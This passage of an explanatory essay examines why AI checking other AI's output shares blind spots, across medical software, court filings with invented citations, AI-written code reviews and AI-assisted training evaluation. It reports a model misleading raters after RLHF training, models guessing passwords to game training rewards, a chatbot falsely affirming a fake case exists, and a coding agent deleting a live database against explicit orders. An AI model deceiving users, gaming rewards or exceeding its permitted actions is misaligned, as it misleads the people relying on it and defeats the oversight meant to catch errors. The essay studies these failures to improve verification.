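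The rules also allow one AI to build on another's output. Exempt software may analyse medical information, and FDA counts a summary of what approved image-detection software found as medical information. The agency also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against some tools that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. One example is software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis, which a professional then reviews, revises and finalises. The radiologist may already have used AI to reach those findings, so the professional's review could be the first human judgement that no AI has influenced. If the professional asks a chatbot whether the draft is right, AI may have influenced every human judgement in the process.

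The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to let a clinician do, not how she actually reviews its advice. The guidance's explanation of the condition doesn't address a clinician who uses a second AI for the review. Suppose a tool recommends a drug and cites a treatment guideline. A doctor who reads the guideline can judge the recommendation for herself. If she asks a chatbot whether the guideline supports the drug, she may simply be relying on the chatbot instead of the tool. Both products could meet the condition by showing their sources, even if she reads none of them. If the tool misread the guideline and both products run on the same model, the chatbot may also make the same mistake.

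Excluding urgent decisions doesn't solve this, because clinicians can be short of time even when a decision isn't urgent. A doctor in a hurry has a reason to ask another AI for a verdict. She could still use that AI for a real review by having it find the relevant guideline passage, then reading the passage herself and comparing it with the patient's record.

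## Law: citations checked with AI

Courts judge lawyers by what they actually checked, even if their software would have let them check more. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court in New York held that this inquiry requires at least reading the cases cited.

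Several people should check a citation before it affects a judgment:

| Person | What they should check | Against what |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who drafts | Each case exists and supports the point | The published opinion |
| Lawyer who co-signs | The same, without just trusting the drafter | The published opinion |
| Opposing lawyer | The other side's cases are real and relevant | A legal database, then the opinion |
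| Judge's clerk | The cases in the filings and in any draft order | A legal database, then the opinion |
| Judge | The cases the order relies on | The published opinion |

All five should read the same court opinion. Sharing that source does little harm, because the opinion determines whether the citation is right. The checks become unreliable when people rely on an AI or on each other to tell them what the opinion says.

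### Three lawyers who used AI to check

The best-known failure came in a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. Steven Schwartz, whose firm's database had limited coverage of federal cases, asked ChatGPT for cases that supported his argument, and it invented several. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. Judge Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) that LoDuca read the filing for flow and grammar but did not look at any of the cases.

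Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese, a case it had invented, was real. ChatGPT answered that it was, and that it was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases. Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that the answer had misled him before he filed. He later said that he asked only after Judge Castel had raised the possibility of sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake, and that the answer confirmed his doubts about ChatGPT. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. The uncertainty about timing also makes this famous episode weaker evidence that a chatbot's reassurance caused a false filing.

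The episode is better evidence of automation bias. Schwartz had also looked up the Varghese citation himself and found nothing, but he still vouched for the case. He testified that he thought ChatGPT must have found it somewhere, perhaps as an unpublished decision. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, but wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not improper in itself.

In the California Court of Appeal case *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the lawyer Amir Mostafavi drafted his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and checked the results for errors with other AI platforms. He then filed them without reading the enhanced versions. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The court fined him $10,000 and held that lawyers "cannot delegate that role to AI, computers, robots" or any other technology.

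The court listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the tools Mostafavi relied on. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court, identifies Claude, Gemini and Grok as the checkers and concludes that AI cannot verify AI. If three checkers had each missed half of the 21 fabrications independently, all three would have missed only two or three. But the opinion doesn't record what Mostafavi asked the tools or how they responded. They may have shared a blind spot, lacked access to the cases, or flagged problems that he ignored.

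The third lawyer, Steven Feldman, described the most elaborate process to Judge Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. He said he had found cases through web searches and then put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He ran some arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used a citation checker called Paxton AI, and then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again". By his own count, 14 of the 60 cases cited did not exist. He suggested that the automated checks had introduced the errors, which he had mistaken for corrections.

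Failla did not believe this. In a February 2026 decision, she found that AI had invented the cases and that Feldman had never properly verified them. She added that he would have broken Rule 11 even if his account were true, because he submitted cases without reading them. She had already warned him that he must know how to confirm a case on Westlaw "without the added benefit of AI tools". After false citations appeared in two more filings, she entered judgment against his client.

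One of those filings was his written response to her first threat of sanctions. He said he had used NotebookLM, a Google AI tool that works from documents the user supplies, to confirm that his text matched his information. The response attributed to the Mata decision a quotation from an article about it. The tool could have approved the quotation if the article was among the documents he supplied, but nobody established whether that happened.

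These three cases can't show how often AI checks fail, because courts have no false citations to punish when a check catches them all. The cases also don't measure error correlation. They do show that courts didn't accept Mostafavi's use of several platforms or Feldman's supposed three rounds of checks as a substitute for reading the cited cases.

More often, the lawyer doesn't check. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) describes a New York lawyer who admitted breaking his firm's rule that lawyers personally review AI research. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, reports that the large firm Sullivan & Cromwell told a bankruptcy court that its AI policies "were not followed" for an emergency motion. Such cases are evidence of carelessness, not of correlated errors. Checking with a different AI, or even with the same one, might have caught some of the mistakes.

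### How an invented case got into a court order

A dispute over a dog named Kyra shows that a false citation can pass every reader even if none of them consults the same AI. The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) traces the citation through these steps:

1. A friend sent Leslie Munoz an online article about pet custody. It cited *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a California Supreme Court decision on the emotional wellbeing of people in custody disputes. No such case exists.
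2. Munoz's lawyer, Roxanne Bonar, cited it in a letter to the other side, along with a second false citation. Munoz's declaration to the court cited it too.
3. The lawyer for her former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, replied without questioning it. After winning the hearing, Munoz had no need to press the point, because the court asked Torres's lawyer to write up the order, and that lawyer included both citations.
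4. The court commissioner signed the order.
5. When Torres appealed, Bonar cited the cases again. She later explained that she had assumed citations in the court's own record "had already been vetted".

*Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) describes how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. To each reader, the previous reader's acceptance looked like evidence that someone had checked the citation. When Bonar relied on the order, it seemed to confirm a citation that had come from her own side.

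Torres's lawyer eventually told the appeal court that the cases were invented. Bonar replied that they were valid and supplied a decision date and further references for Twigg, which were also false. She could not remember where she had found them, but conceded that they might have come from AI. She had no paid subscription to a legal database. If she did get them from AI, it reinforced a false claim when her opponent's objection should have prompted her to check the law reports.

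The appeal court held that the commissioner was wrong to rely on cases that did not exist. But it let the order stand because Torres's own lawyer had drafted it and not objected in time. Bonar had to pay $5,000, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). It remains unclear whether AI invented Twigg.

Judges' staff can also introduce AI errors. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, wrote to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that this had happened in their chambers. An intern for Neals had used ChatGPT, and a clerk for Wingate had used Perplexity, an AI search service, in preparing orders that the judges later withdrew. Both judges wrote that the drafts had gone out before their usual review. Like the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, these orders are examples of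 a missing check rather than a check that failed because it used AI.

### What opposing lawyers catch

An opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of Schwartz's cases. A co-defendant's lawyer, Joel MacMull, found Feldman's errors within days, and another firm alerted Sullivan & Cromwell to its mistakes. Courts sometimes order the lawyers who filed false citations to pay the other side for this work. Barago cites an Oregon appeal in which they had to pay just over $8,000.

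But Mostafavi's opponents noticed nothing until the court raised the matter, and the court refused to award them any of the penalty. The ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* reports similar criticism from a Minnesota court, which wrote that it "should not be left as the last line of defense" and that lawyers must do a basic check of the other side's cases. In the same article, the ethics lawyer Thomas Wilkinson calls punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate a slippery slope. The UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* notes that American lawyers have no formal duty to investigate everything an opponent files, although courts have increasingly expected it in recent rulings.

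Wilkinson says that lawyers may once have double-checked an opponent's citation only if it looked odd or supported an unusual claim. That habit made sense when most errors were slips, but an AI can produce a false citation that looks routine. Asking a chatbot whether the citations look right may not protect an opponent any better. Feldman twice asked MacMull to review his corrected brief before filing it. MacMull refused, which kept his later check separate from Feldman's drafting. He later found another nonexistent case in Feldman's next brief.

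### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

An American case citation gives the reporter, volume and page where a case is printed. ChatGPT's citation for Varghese, "925 F.3d 1339", refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, but that page is part of a different case. Looking it up takes moments and requires little legal judgement, and the result doesn't depend on how plausible the invented case sounds.

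A real case cited for something it does not say passes this test. The name, court and page are all correct, so the database seems to confirm the citation. Someone has to open the opinion to find the problem, and how much they must read depends on the error:

| Check | Invented case | Real case, invented quotation | Real case that does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | Caught | Missed | Missed |
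| Search the opinion for the quotation | Caught | Caught | Missed if the quotation is genuine or there is none |
| Read the opinion | Caught | Caught | Usually caught |

MacMull's first list contained at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real cases that did not contain the quotations Feldman attributed to them. Checking only whether each case existed would have caught the 13 but missed the other eight. It would have helped even less with Mostafavi's briefs, where only a few cases were invented and most of the false quotations were attributed to real cases.

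A text search would have exposed one of Mostafavi's errors. He quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in the opinion. His misuse of *Peake v. Underwood* was harder to catch. He cited it for the rule that filing a second motion to end a case, without new facts or law, is frivolous and can bring sanctions. *Peake* concerns sanctions for a different kind of frivolous filing and doesn't discuss second motions, but a reader who skimmed it for the word "sanctions" might have missed the error.

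The misdescription can be subtler. Barago gives the example of an opinion cited for "abuse of discretion", a deferential standard of appeal, when the court had considered the question afresh. A decision published by the New York Courts describes a party who cited a 1986 case for the principle that courts excuse people without lawyers who misunderstand local procedure. The 1986 case did concern whether to set aside a judgment, but all the parties were companies.

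These errors are a harder test of a checker's independence, because catching them takes interpretation. A model working from memory may recall that Peake involved frivolous filings and approve the citation on that basis. Even when given the full opinion, it may repeat the first model's misreading, as the results from Zhang and Martinez and from the Colombian benchmark suggest.

Different models may also fail on the same requests. The California court in Noland cited another judge's observation that AI is more likely to invent authorities when few or no real ones support what the user wants. A lawyer with a weak argument is asking for support that doesn't exist, whichever model they use. The lawyer also has a reason to accept a generous reading of a real case.

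Connecting an AI to a legal database makes invented cases less likely, but the AI may still misdescribe real ones. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw. Between 17% and 33% of the tools' answers contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. The researchers ran the tests in 2024, so current tools may do much better. The figures combine false statements of law with misdescribed sources, and they come from answers to research questions, not checks of a finished brief. They don't show how many of one AI's misdescriptions another would catch.

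As tools improve, real cases that are misdescribed could make up a larger share of the remaining errors. If a firm counted only nonexistent cases, its recorded error rate would then fall towards zero, while its easiest check, looking up whether a case exists, would become less useful.

### Rules that require a check outside AI

Some courts anticipated the problem of using AI to check AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, issued a standing order for all cases before him. It required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or traditional databases. Mostafavi's other platforms would not have counted as a check under that wording.

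The English High Court took a similar approach in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). It held that lawyers who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them to advise clients or argue in court. The court's examples of such sources included the government's legislation website, the National Archives' collection of judgments and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. In a case heard alongside *Ayinde*, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Under this duty, the solicitor with the tenant's letter would have had to look up the appeal period no matter how many AIs had confirmed the 30 days.

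American bar guidance is usually less specific. The New York State Bar Association's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* reports the American Bar Association's position that lawyers must "independently verify" AI output. A lawyer could take that to include asking a second AI. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon recommended checking citations with a "reliable service", which leaves open whether the service may be an AI.

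The case for the stricter rules is that looking up a citation takes little effort, catches nearly every invented case and doesn't share the drafting model's errors. The court can also ask specifically whether the lawyer opened the opinion. Certification alone achieves less. LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without reading the cases, and Sullivan & Cromwell already had training requirements and a policy.

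The cost of legal databases helps explain why lawyers turn to AI, but it is a weaker excuse for not checking the output. Schwartz's firm had limited access to the databases, Feldman had given up a subscription because of its cost, and Bonar had none. Feldman complained to the court about the "walled garden" of Westlaw and Lexis, but admitted that he could have used both at a bar association library and said he had not had time. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could look up a reported case.

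A more serious objection is that a "traditional database" no longer means a check without AI. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext, a research service whose AI assistant Feldman had used, and integrated it into Westlaw. A lawyer who asks a database's assistant whether Peake supports an argument gets another AI reading of the case, possibly from the same model that drafted the brief.

Failla's instruction to Feldman avoids this difficulty because it specifies how he must use Westlaw, and her final decision also requires him to read the cases. A rule could avoid it too by requiring a person to open the opinion and find the passage that supports each claim. AI could still suggest where to look. If it pointed to the sanctions passage in Peake, the lawyer would still have to notice that the court was discussing a different kind of filing.

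## Software and engineering: code, tests and reviews from related models

Programmers, unlike lawyers, can check their work by running it. A *test* runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. The test is an independent check if the expected result comes from a published rule, a measurement or an older program known to be right. But if the model that wrote the program also supplied the expected result, both may contain the same error, and the test would still pass.

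One model can now write a change to a program, a related model can write the tests, and another model can review the change before an engineer reads the review and approves it. On the code-sharing site GitHub, developers propose changes as *pull requests*, which others can comment on before the project accepts them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. They found AI reviews on 248,641 of these, and in 208,145 cases a reviewer was the same product that had written the code. Among pull requests with AI reviews, Copilot reviewed most of its own, while other products reviewed nearly all of Claude Code's and Cursor's. Some of those other products may still run on the same model as the product that wrote the code.

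### A fuel calculator that passes every stage

Suppose a flying club asks an AI for a program that works out how much fuel a plane must keep in reserve. International rules require enough for 45 minutes of flight in a piston-engined plane and 30 minutes in a jet. The club tells the AI only to follow the rules, and the AI swaps the two figures. For a piston plane that burns 40 litres an hour, the program gives a reserve of 20 litres instead of 30.

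A related model reads the same request, makes the same mistake about the rules, and writes a test that expects 20 litres. The program returns 20, so the test passes. A third model reports that the code is tidy and passes the tests, and recommends approval. The engineer sees a passing test and a favourable review, and approves the change. If she had looked up the rule and worked out one case by hand, she would have got 30 litres and found the error.

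The club is hypothetical, but the swapped figures come from an experiment by Zietsman, who planted five errors in short functions and had four AI tools review each function five times. Each error broke a convention of a particular field, such as aviation or medicine. Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Amazon Q missed the fuel error every time, and Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule. Google's Gemini always caught the error. None of the four ever caught a breach of a medical coding rule that forbids recording the cause of an injury as the main diagnosis. A reviewer from another model family, such as Gemini, would thus have helped with the fuel error but perhaps not with the medical coding error.

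Five planted errors can't show how common such mistakes are, but they suggest that these mistakes are more dangerous than textbook programming bugs, because Claude had caught all five textbook bugs in an earlier test. Zietsman had to repeat one experiment because comments in the code stated the correct conventions, which gave the reviewer something to compare the code with. The club could deliberately give its reviewer the same help by including the text of the fuel rule in its request.

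### Tests that repeat the mistake

In the example, the second model misunderstood the rule independently of the first. Seeing faulty code makes a bad test more likely. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests for them. Tests written from the task description alone, in a new session, exposed about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written in the conversation that had produced the code.

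Starting a new session didn't help if the model could still see the code. Tests written from both the code and the description caught a share of faults 13 percentage points lower than tests written from the description alone. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem. Neither the number of tests nor the amount of code they ran explained the difference, so the researchers suspect that the models wrote the wrong expected results into the tests.

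Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers picked faults that were hard to expose. A model can also still misread the description the same way twice when the code is hidden.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code in LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, found a similar effect with real bugs from open-source Java projects. One function was meant to treat two pieces of text as equal if they had the same characters, even if the program stored them differently. The faulty version treated them as different, and a model that saw it wrote a test requiring that wrong answer. Across 11 models, seeing faulty code led to more tests that required the faulty behavior and fewer that exposed it. Results improved when the model described what the function was meant to do, then wrote tests from that description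 without the code. Adding the description but leaving the code in view was not enough.

A model can be a good test writer if something else supplies the expected results. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied repairs to programs that had to keep giving the same results after an update to the software they ran on. The old program, running on the old software, supplied the expected results, so a test writer only needed to find inputs that would expose wrong repairs. Typical inputs let through 41% of the possible wrong repairs. One unusual input, which the researchers wrote from the published notes on the update, cut this to 6.5%. Up to three inputs from a model that had seen the notes but not the repairs cut it to 7.0%, also from 41%.

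The model did worse when it also had to judge which inputs should still give the old result. When the researchers kept only the inputs it had marked that way, 15.7% of wrong repairs got through, because it had mislabelled some of the inputs that revealed the change.

Chen and colleagues also found that models' tests of their own repairs were no worse than their tests of other models' repairs. The strongest model wrote the best tests, so ability seemed to matter more than independence. That comparison covered only 21 tasks and four model families. The old program also supplied the expected results, so a model that misunderstood the update could choose a useless input but couldn't write a wrong expected result into a test. In the fuel example, the test writer supplies both the input and the expected result, so a shared misunderstanding does more harm.

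### What an AI review adds

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on sequences of 20 programming requests from real projects. They checked the code with hidden tests from the projects' developers. The models often submitted wrong code that had passed tests they wrote themselves.

Each model then reviewed 1,090 of these wrong programs and 1,090 correct ones for the same requests. Seven of the models, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The three OpenAI models were stricter, but they rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct programs. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

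The models accepted correct programs at most about 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Suppose one change in ten is wrong, and a reviewer accepts 92% of correct changes and 77% of wrong ones. The reviewer's approval then lowers the chance that a change is wrong only from 10% to 8.5%. These errors were difficult, since the agents that made them had already missed them, but a second check needs to catch the errors that the first one missed.

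Unnoticed errors also made later work worse. Requests that built on a mistake failed about twice as often as others, partly because they tended to be harder. When the hidden tests had confirmed that an agent's own code worked, the agent did nearly as well with it as with human code. Telling agents that their work had failed and giving them one chance to repair it raised the share of sequences completed from 51% to 59%. For two of the models, one round of feedback naming the failed tests helped about as much as three rounds saying only that something was wrong.

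AI can be much better at finding some kinds of error. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which automated systems without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of the flaws they found. Many security flaws show up when a checker attacks the program or makes it crash, whereas the fuel calculator runs without crashing and gives a believable number.

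### What the engineer does with the review

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 AI-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% had a review by a person. Some people may have read the code without commenting.

The researchers also compared AI-written and human-written changes in the same projects. Among the changes a person reviewed, an AI also reviewed 81% of the AI-written ones and 46% of the human-written ones. So engineers often had an AI's opinion available when they most needed an independent one, although the data don't show which review came first. A human comment is also weak evidence that someone checked the code. Across all AI-written changes, 28% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, and the comments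 the researchers classed as human review included remarks such as "thanks".

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, but they reported checking both in largely similar ways.

Ghanem cites a 2023 experiment by Neil Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Assistants have improved greatly since then, and the participants wrote code rather than reviewing it. None of these three studies measured whether engineers miss more errors after reading an AI's review, so the experiments on doctors are a better guide to how much engineers might defer to the AI.

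### Forty-eight programs and a million test cases

The club could use a different model at each stage. Two studies from 2026 tested how much this might help by having several models write the same program.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents, using the original specification for a program that decides when to launch a missile interceptor. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed 200 screening tests. They then ran these 48 programs on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

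The most common fault was a mistake in geometry. The program had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them, especially when they lie almost in a line. This mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in different languages. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same cases. Geometry had also caused many of the human programmers' shared faults in the original experiment, so an engineer might well have made the same kind of mistake.

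Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

The fall in the average overstates the benefit of voting, because one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single programs' failures. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures, so most of the apparent improvement came from outvoting one bad program. Voting couldn't correct the geometry mistake when two of the three programs had made it.

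In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. They measured reliability as the share of cases in which a program, or the majority of a group, passed every test for a problem. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.91 for a majority of five.

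| Source of the programs | Share of the expected gain, three programs | Share of the expected gain, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 27% | 24% |
| At least two models | 44% | 44% |

The expected gain is the improvement voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently. Using different models increased the share of this gain achieved much more than changing the programming language did, and changing the prompt made little difference. But no combination of models beat the best single model. The most reliable pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone.

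The expected gain assumes that all tests of a program are equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from hard tests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, rather than from similarity between the AI models. The AI models were also mostly small or old, although Cuadron and Gupta found that newer ones fail together too. On the same 16% of sequences, all ten of their models failed on the first attempt, and on another 16% all ten succeeded. If the models had failed independently, fewer than one sequence would have fallen into either group.

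Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault, which was using the overall size of a grid instead of the arrangement of the values in it. Two checkers can therefore appear more independent than they are if the same misunderstanding makes them fail on different inputs.

### What two checkers can share

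Ghanem lists six things that a program's author and its checker can have in common. The table applies them to the fuel calculator.

| What they share | In the fuel example | Does another vendor's model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Web pages that confuse the two reserves | Usually not |
| Model ancestry | The same starting weights, or training on the same model's outputs | Partly |
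| Later training and evaluation | Similar habits about what to approve | Yes |
| Tools and context | The same instructions, or a retrieved document with the wrong figures | Not if the club keeps the same setup |
| Method of checking | Both rely on a model's judgement | No |
| Standard for comparison | Both use a model's idea of the rule instead of the rule | No |

Shared training data may explain why models from different companies make similar coding errors. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. It found weaknesses in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same errors across models. The last two rows matter most for the fuel calculator. A test that uses figures from the aviation rules would catch the error even if the same model had written the code and the rest of the tests.

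According to Ghanem, the IEEE 1012 standard doesn't address this kind of sharing. It describes technical, managerial and financial independence, which broadly means that people who didn't develop the software check it, and that the developer controls neither their managers nor their budget. One firm could use Claude to write the fuel calculator, and a second could use Claude to check it and still satisfy the standard.

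Given the standard's purpose, the second firm arguably lacks technical independence if its technical judgement comes from Claude. But an auditor who looked only at staff, management and funding would find nothing wrong. To find the overlap, the auditor would have to ask which models both firms used and what the second firm compared the program with.

Even a fully independent checker can approve a wrong program if the specification is wrong. Suppose the club's document required 30 minutes of reserve fuel for piston planes. An engineer who checked the program against that document would find that it complied, and a formal proof would show the same. To find the mistake, someone would have to compare the document with the aviation rules. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human, and warns that people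 can easily mistake passing tests for proof that a program is correct.

A specification can also be ambiguous. The one Ron and colleagues used didn't make clear which of two angles a program should compare with a limit. Using either angle is mathematically equivalent, but the two gave different answers in very close cases because of how the specification compared numbers. Some programs failed because they used a different angle from the reference program. Adding reviewers can't settle what an ambiguous requirement means, so Ghanem argues that the people or organisation the system is for should decide.

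Some safeguards limit the damage from an error that every check has missed. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit order to make no changes. The company recovered the data from a backup, then separated development data from live data, improved its recovery tools and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. These safeguards would work even if every reviewer used the same model, though the incident isn't evidence of correlated review errors. Ghanem cautions that actions in physical systems often can't be undone, so engineers who build them can't rely on recovery in the same way.

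## Training and evaluating AI with help from the model under review

AI developers also have review chains. Some people rate a model's answers during training, and others test the finished model before release. Both groups now need help from AI.

One reason to use a model in the review is the amount of material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that experts read hundreds of transcripts of the model at work. To inspect more than a million transcripts from the model's training, Anthropic used recursive summarisation, in which a model summarises the transcripts and then summarises the summaries. At ten minutes each, a million transcripts would take one person about 80 years of full-time work to read.

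Other outputs are short enough to read but too hard to judge, such as a proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Some are both long and hard to judge, such as the logs that AI agents produce. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) gives the example of Docent, a tool that helps evaluators understand these logs and find strange reasoning in them. If the AI that helps is the model under review or a close relative, the evaluator is in the same position as the solicitor who checked a letter with the AI that wrote it.

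### From a rating to a training signal

Assisted rating usually works like this:

1. The model answers a request, often more than once.
2. An assistant, which is also a language model, criticises each answer.
3. A person reads the answers and the criticism, then scores the answers or picks the best one.
4. The developer trains the model to give more answers like those that people preferred.

Developers often add a *reward model* to the last step. This program learns to predict the raters' decisions and can then score far more answers than people could.

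In this review chain, the model that answers is the first model and the assistant is the consulted model. A wrong approval does more damage in training than in a law firm, where it affects one client, because it changes the model's weights and can affect everyone who uses the model.

### What training does to a shared blind spot

Suppose a batch of answers contains 100 flawed ones, half with visible flaws and half with hidden flaws. The rater and her AI assistant catch 90% of the visible flaws but only 10% of the hidden ones, because the assistant makes the same mistake as the model and the rater trusts the assistant. They miss five answers with visible flaws and 45 with hidden flaws. The check halves the number of flawed answers, but 90% of those that remain have hidden flaws.

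Suppose the batch had 1,000 answers and the rater approved all 900 sound ones. In a simple model of training, the next version of the AI gives each kind of answer in proportion to how often the rater approved it. The table shows what happens if the same rater and assistant check each new version.

| Rounds of training | Flawed answers | Share of flaws that are hidden | Share of flaws the rater catches |
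|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 50% | 50% |
| One | 5.3% | 90% | 18% |
| Two | 4.4% | 99% | 11% |
| Three | 3.9% | Almost 100% | 10% |

After training, the AI makes fewer than half as many errors, but the rater catches only one flaw in ten instead of one in two. Neither she nor her assistant has changed. A developer who assumed her miss rate was the same as before training would badly underestimate it.

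Training can also make hidden flaws more common. Suppose the rater still approves 90% of answers with hidden flaws but only 80% of sound answers, perhaps because the assistant objects to expressions of uncertainty. Training then favours the flawed answers, and their share rises from 5% to about 15% after ten rounds. A letter that confidently states that the tenant has 30 days could do better in such training than one that tells her to confirm the deadline.

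Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training on human approval made models better at convincing people with limited time that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. People also accepted wrong answers more often after the training. These people had no AI assistant, so the effect doesn't depend on having one. An assistant could reduce the effect by exposing flaws that people miss, but would do little about flaws that it also misses.

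Anthropic found a related problem while training the model it offers as Claude Mythos 5.1 and, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model describes training tasks that required operating a computer. Some tasks began at a login screen but gave the model no password, so it could earn rewards by guessing common ones. Anthropic had tested new tasks for such loopholes, but with older, less capable models that couldn't find some of them. It also hadn't run its improved tests on older tasks.

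Staff noticed the problem by reading transcripts themselves. An audit then found that about half of the computer tasks rewarded cheating or made it possible, and Anthropic removed these from future training until it could improve them. No human rater had approved the guesses, but here too training rewarded behaviour that an earlier check had missed. It is unclear how much this changed the model. In a separate test, Mythos 5.1 tried to guess passwords every time, but so did all the other released Claude models in the comparison.

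Anthropic has since found that older models catch more of these loopholes when they have more computing time and better instructions. The share of loopholes a model misses therefore depends partly on how the reviewer uses the model.

### Critics that help raters

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) describes an early OpenAI experiment in which models criticised summaries. People who read the criticism found about 50% more flaws. Because the same model could write both summaries and criticism, it could help people find flaws in its own work. However, even large models seemed able to detect some flaws that their criticism didn't mention.

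In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a critic from the GPT-4 family to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. A person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The critic also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked as flawless.

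A critic from the same model family can thus be very useful. People miss many errors because they are tired or rushed, and a critic can point these out even if it shares some of the first model's misconceptions. But neither experiment compared such a critic with an equally capable one from another family, so the experiments don't show how many more errors a less similar critic would have caught. Counting the flaws that people and critics find also leaves out any that both miss.

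*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* cites a study by Woelfle and colleagues (2024) in which people and AI together assessed research evidence with 89% to 96% accuracy, outperforming either one alone. But a review of 106 experiments found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

Raters who read the same criticism may also give more similar scores. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small trial with one paper submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four other people who worked from a single AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from five points to one.

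One paper can't show whether the closer scores were more accurate, and people who shared one human critique might have agreed just as much. But four such similar scores may be little more useful to a developer than one.

### Raters who consult AI unasked

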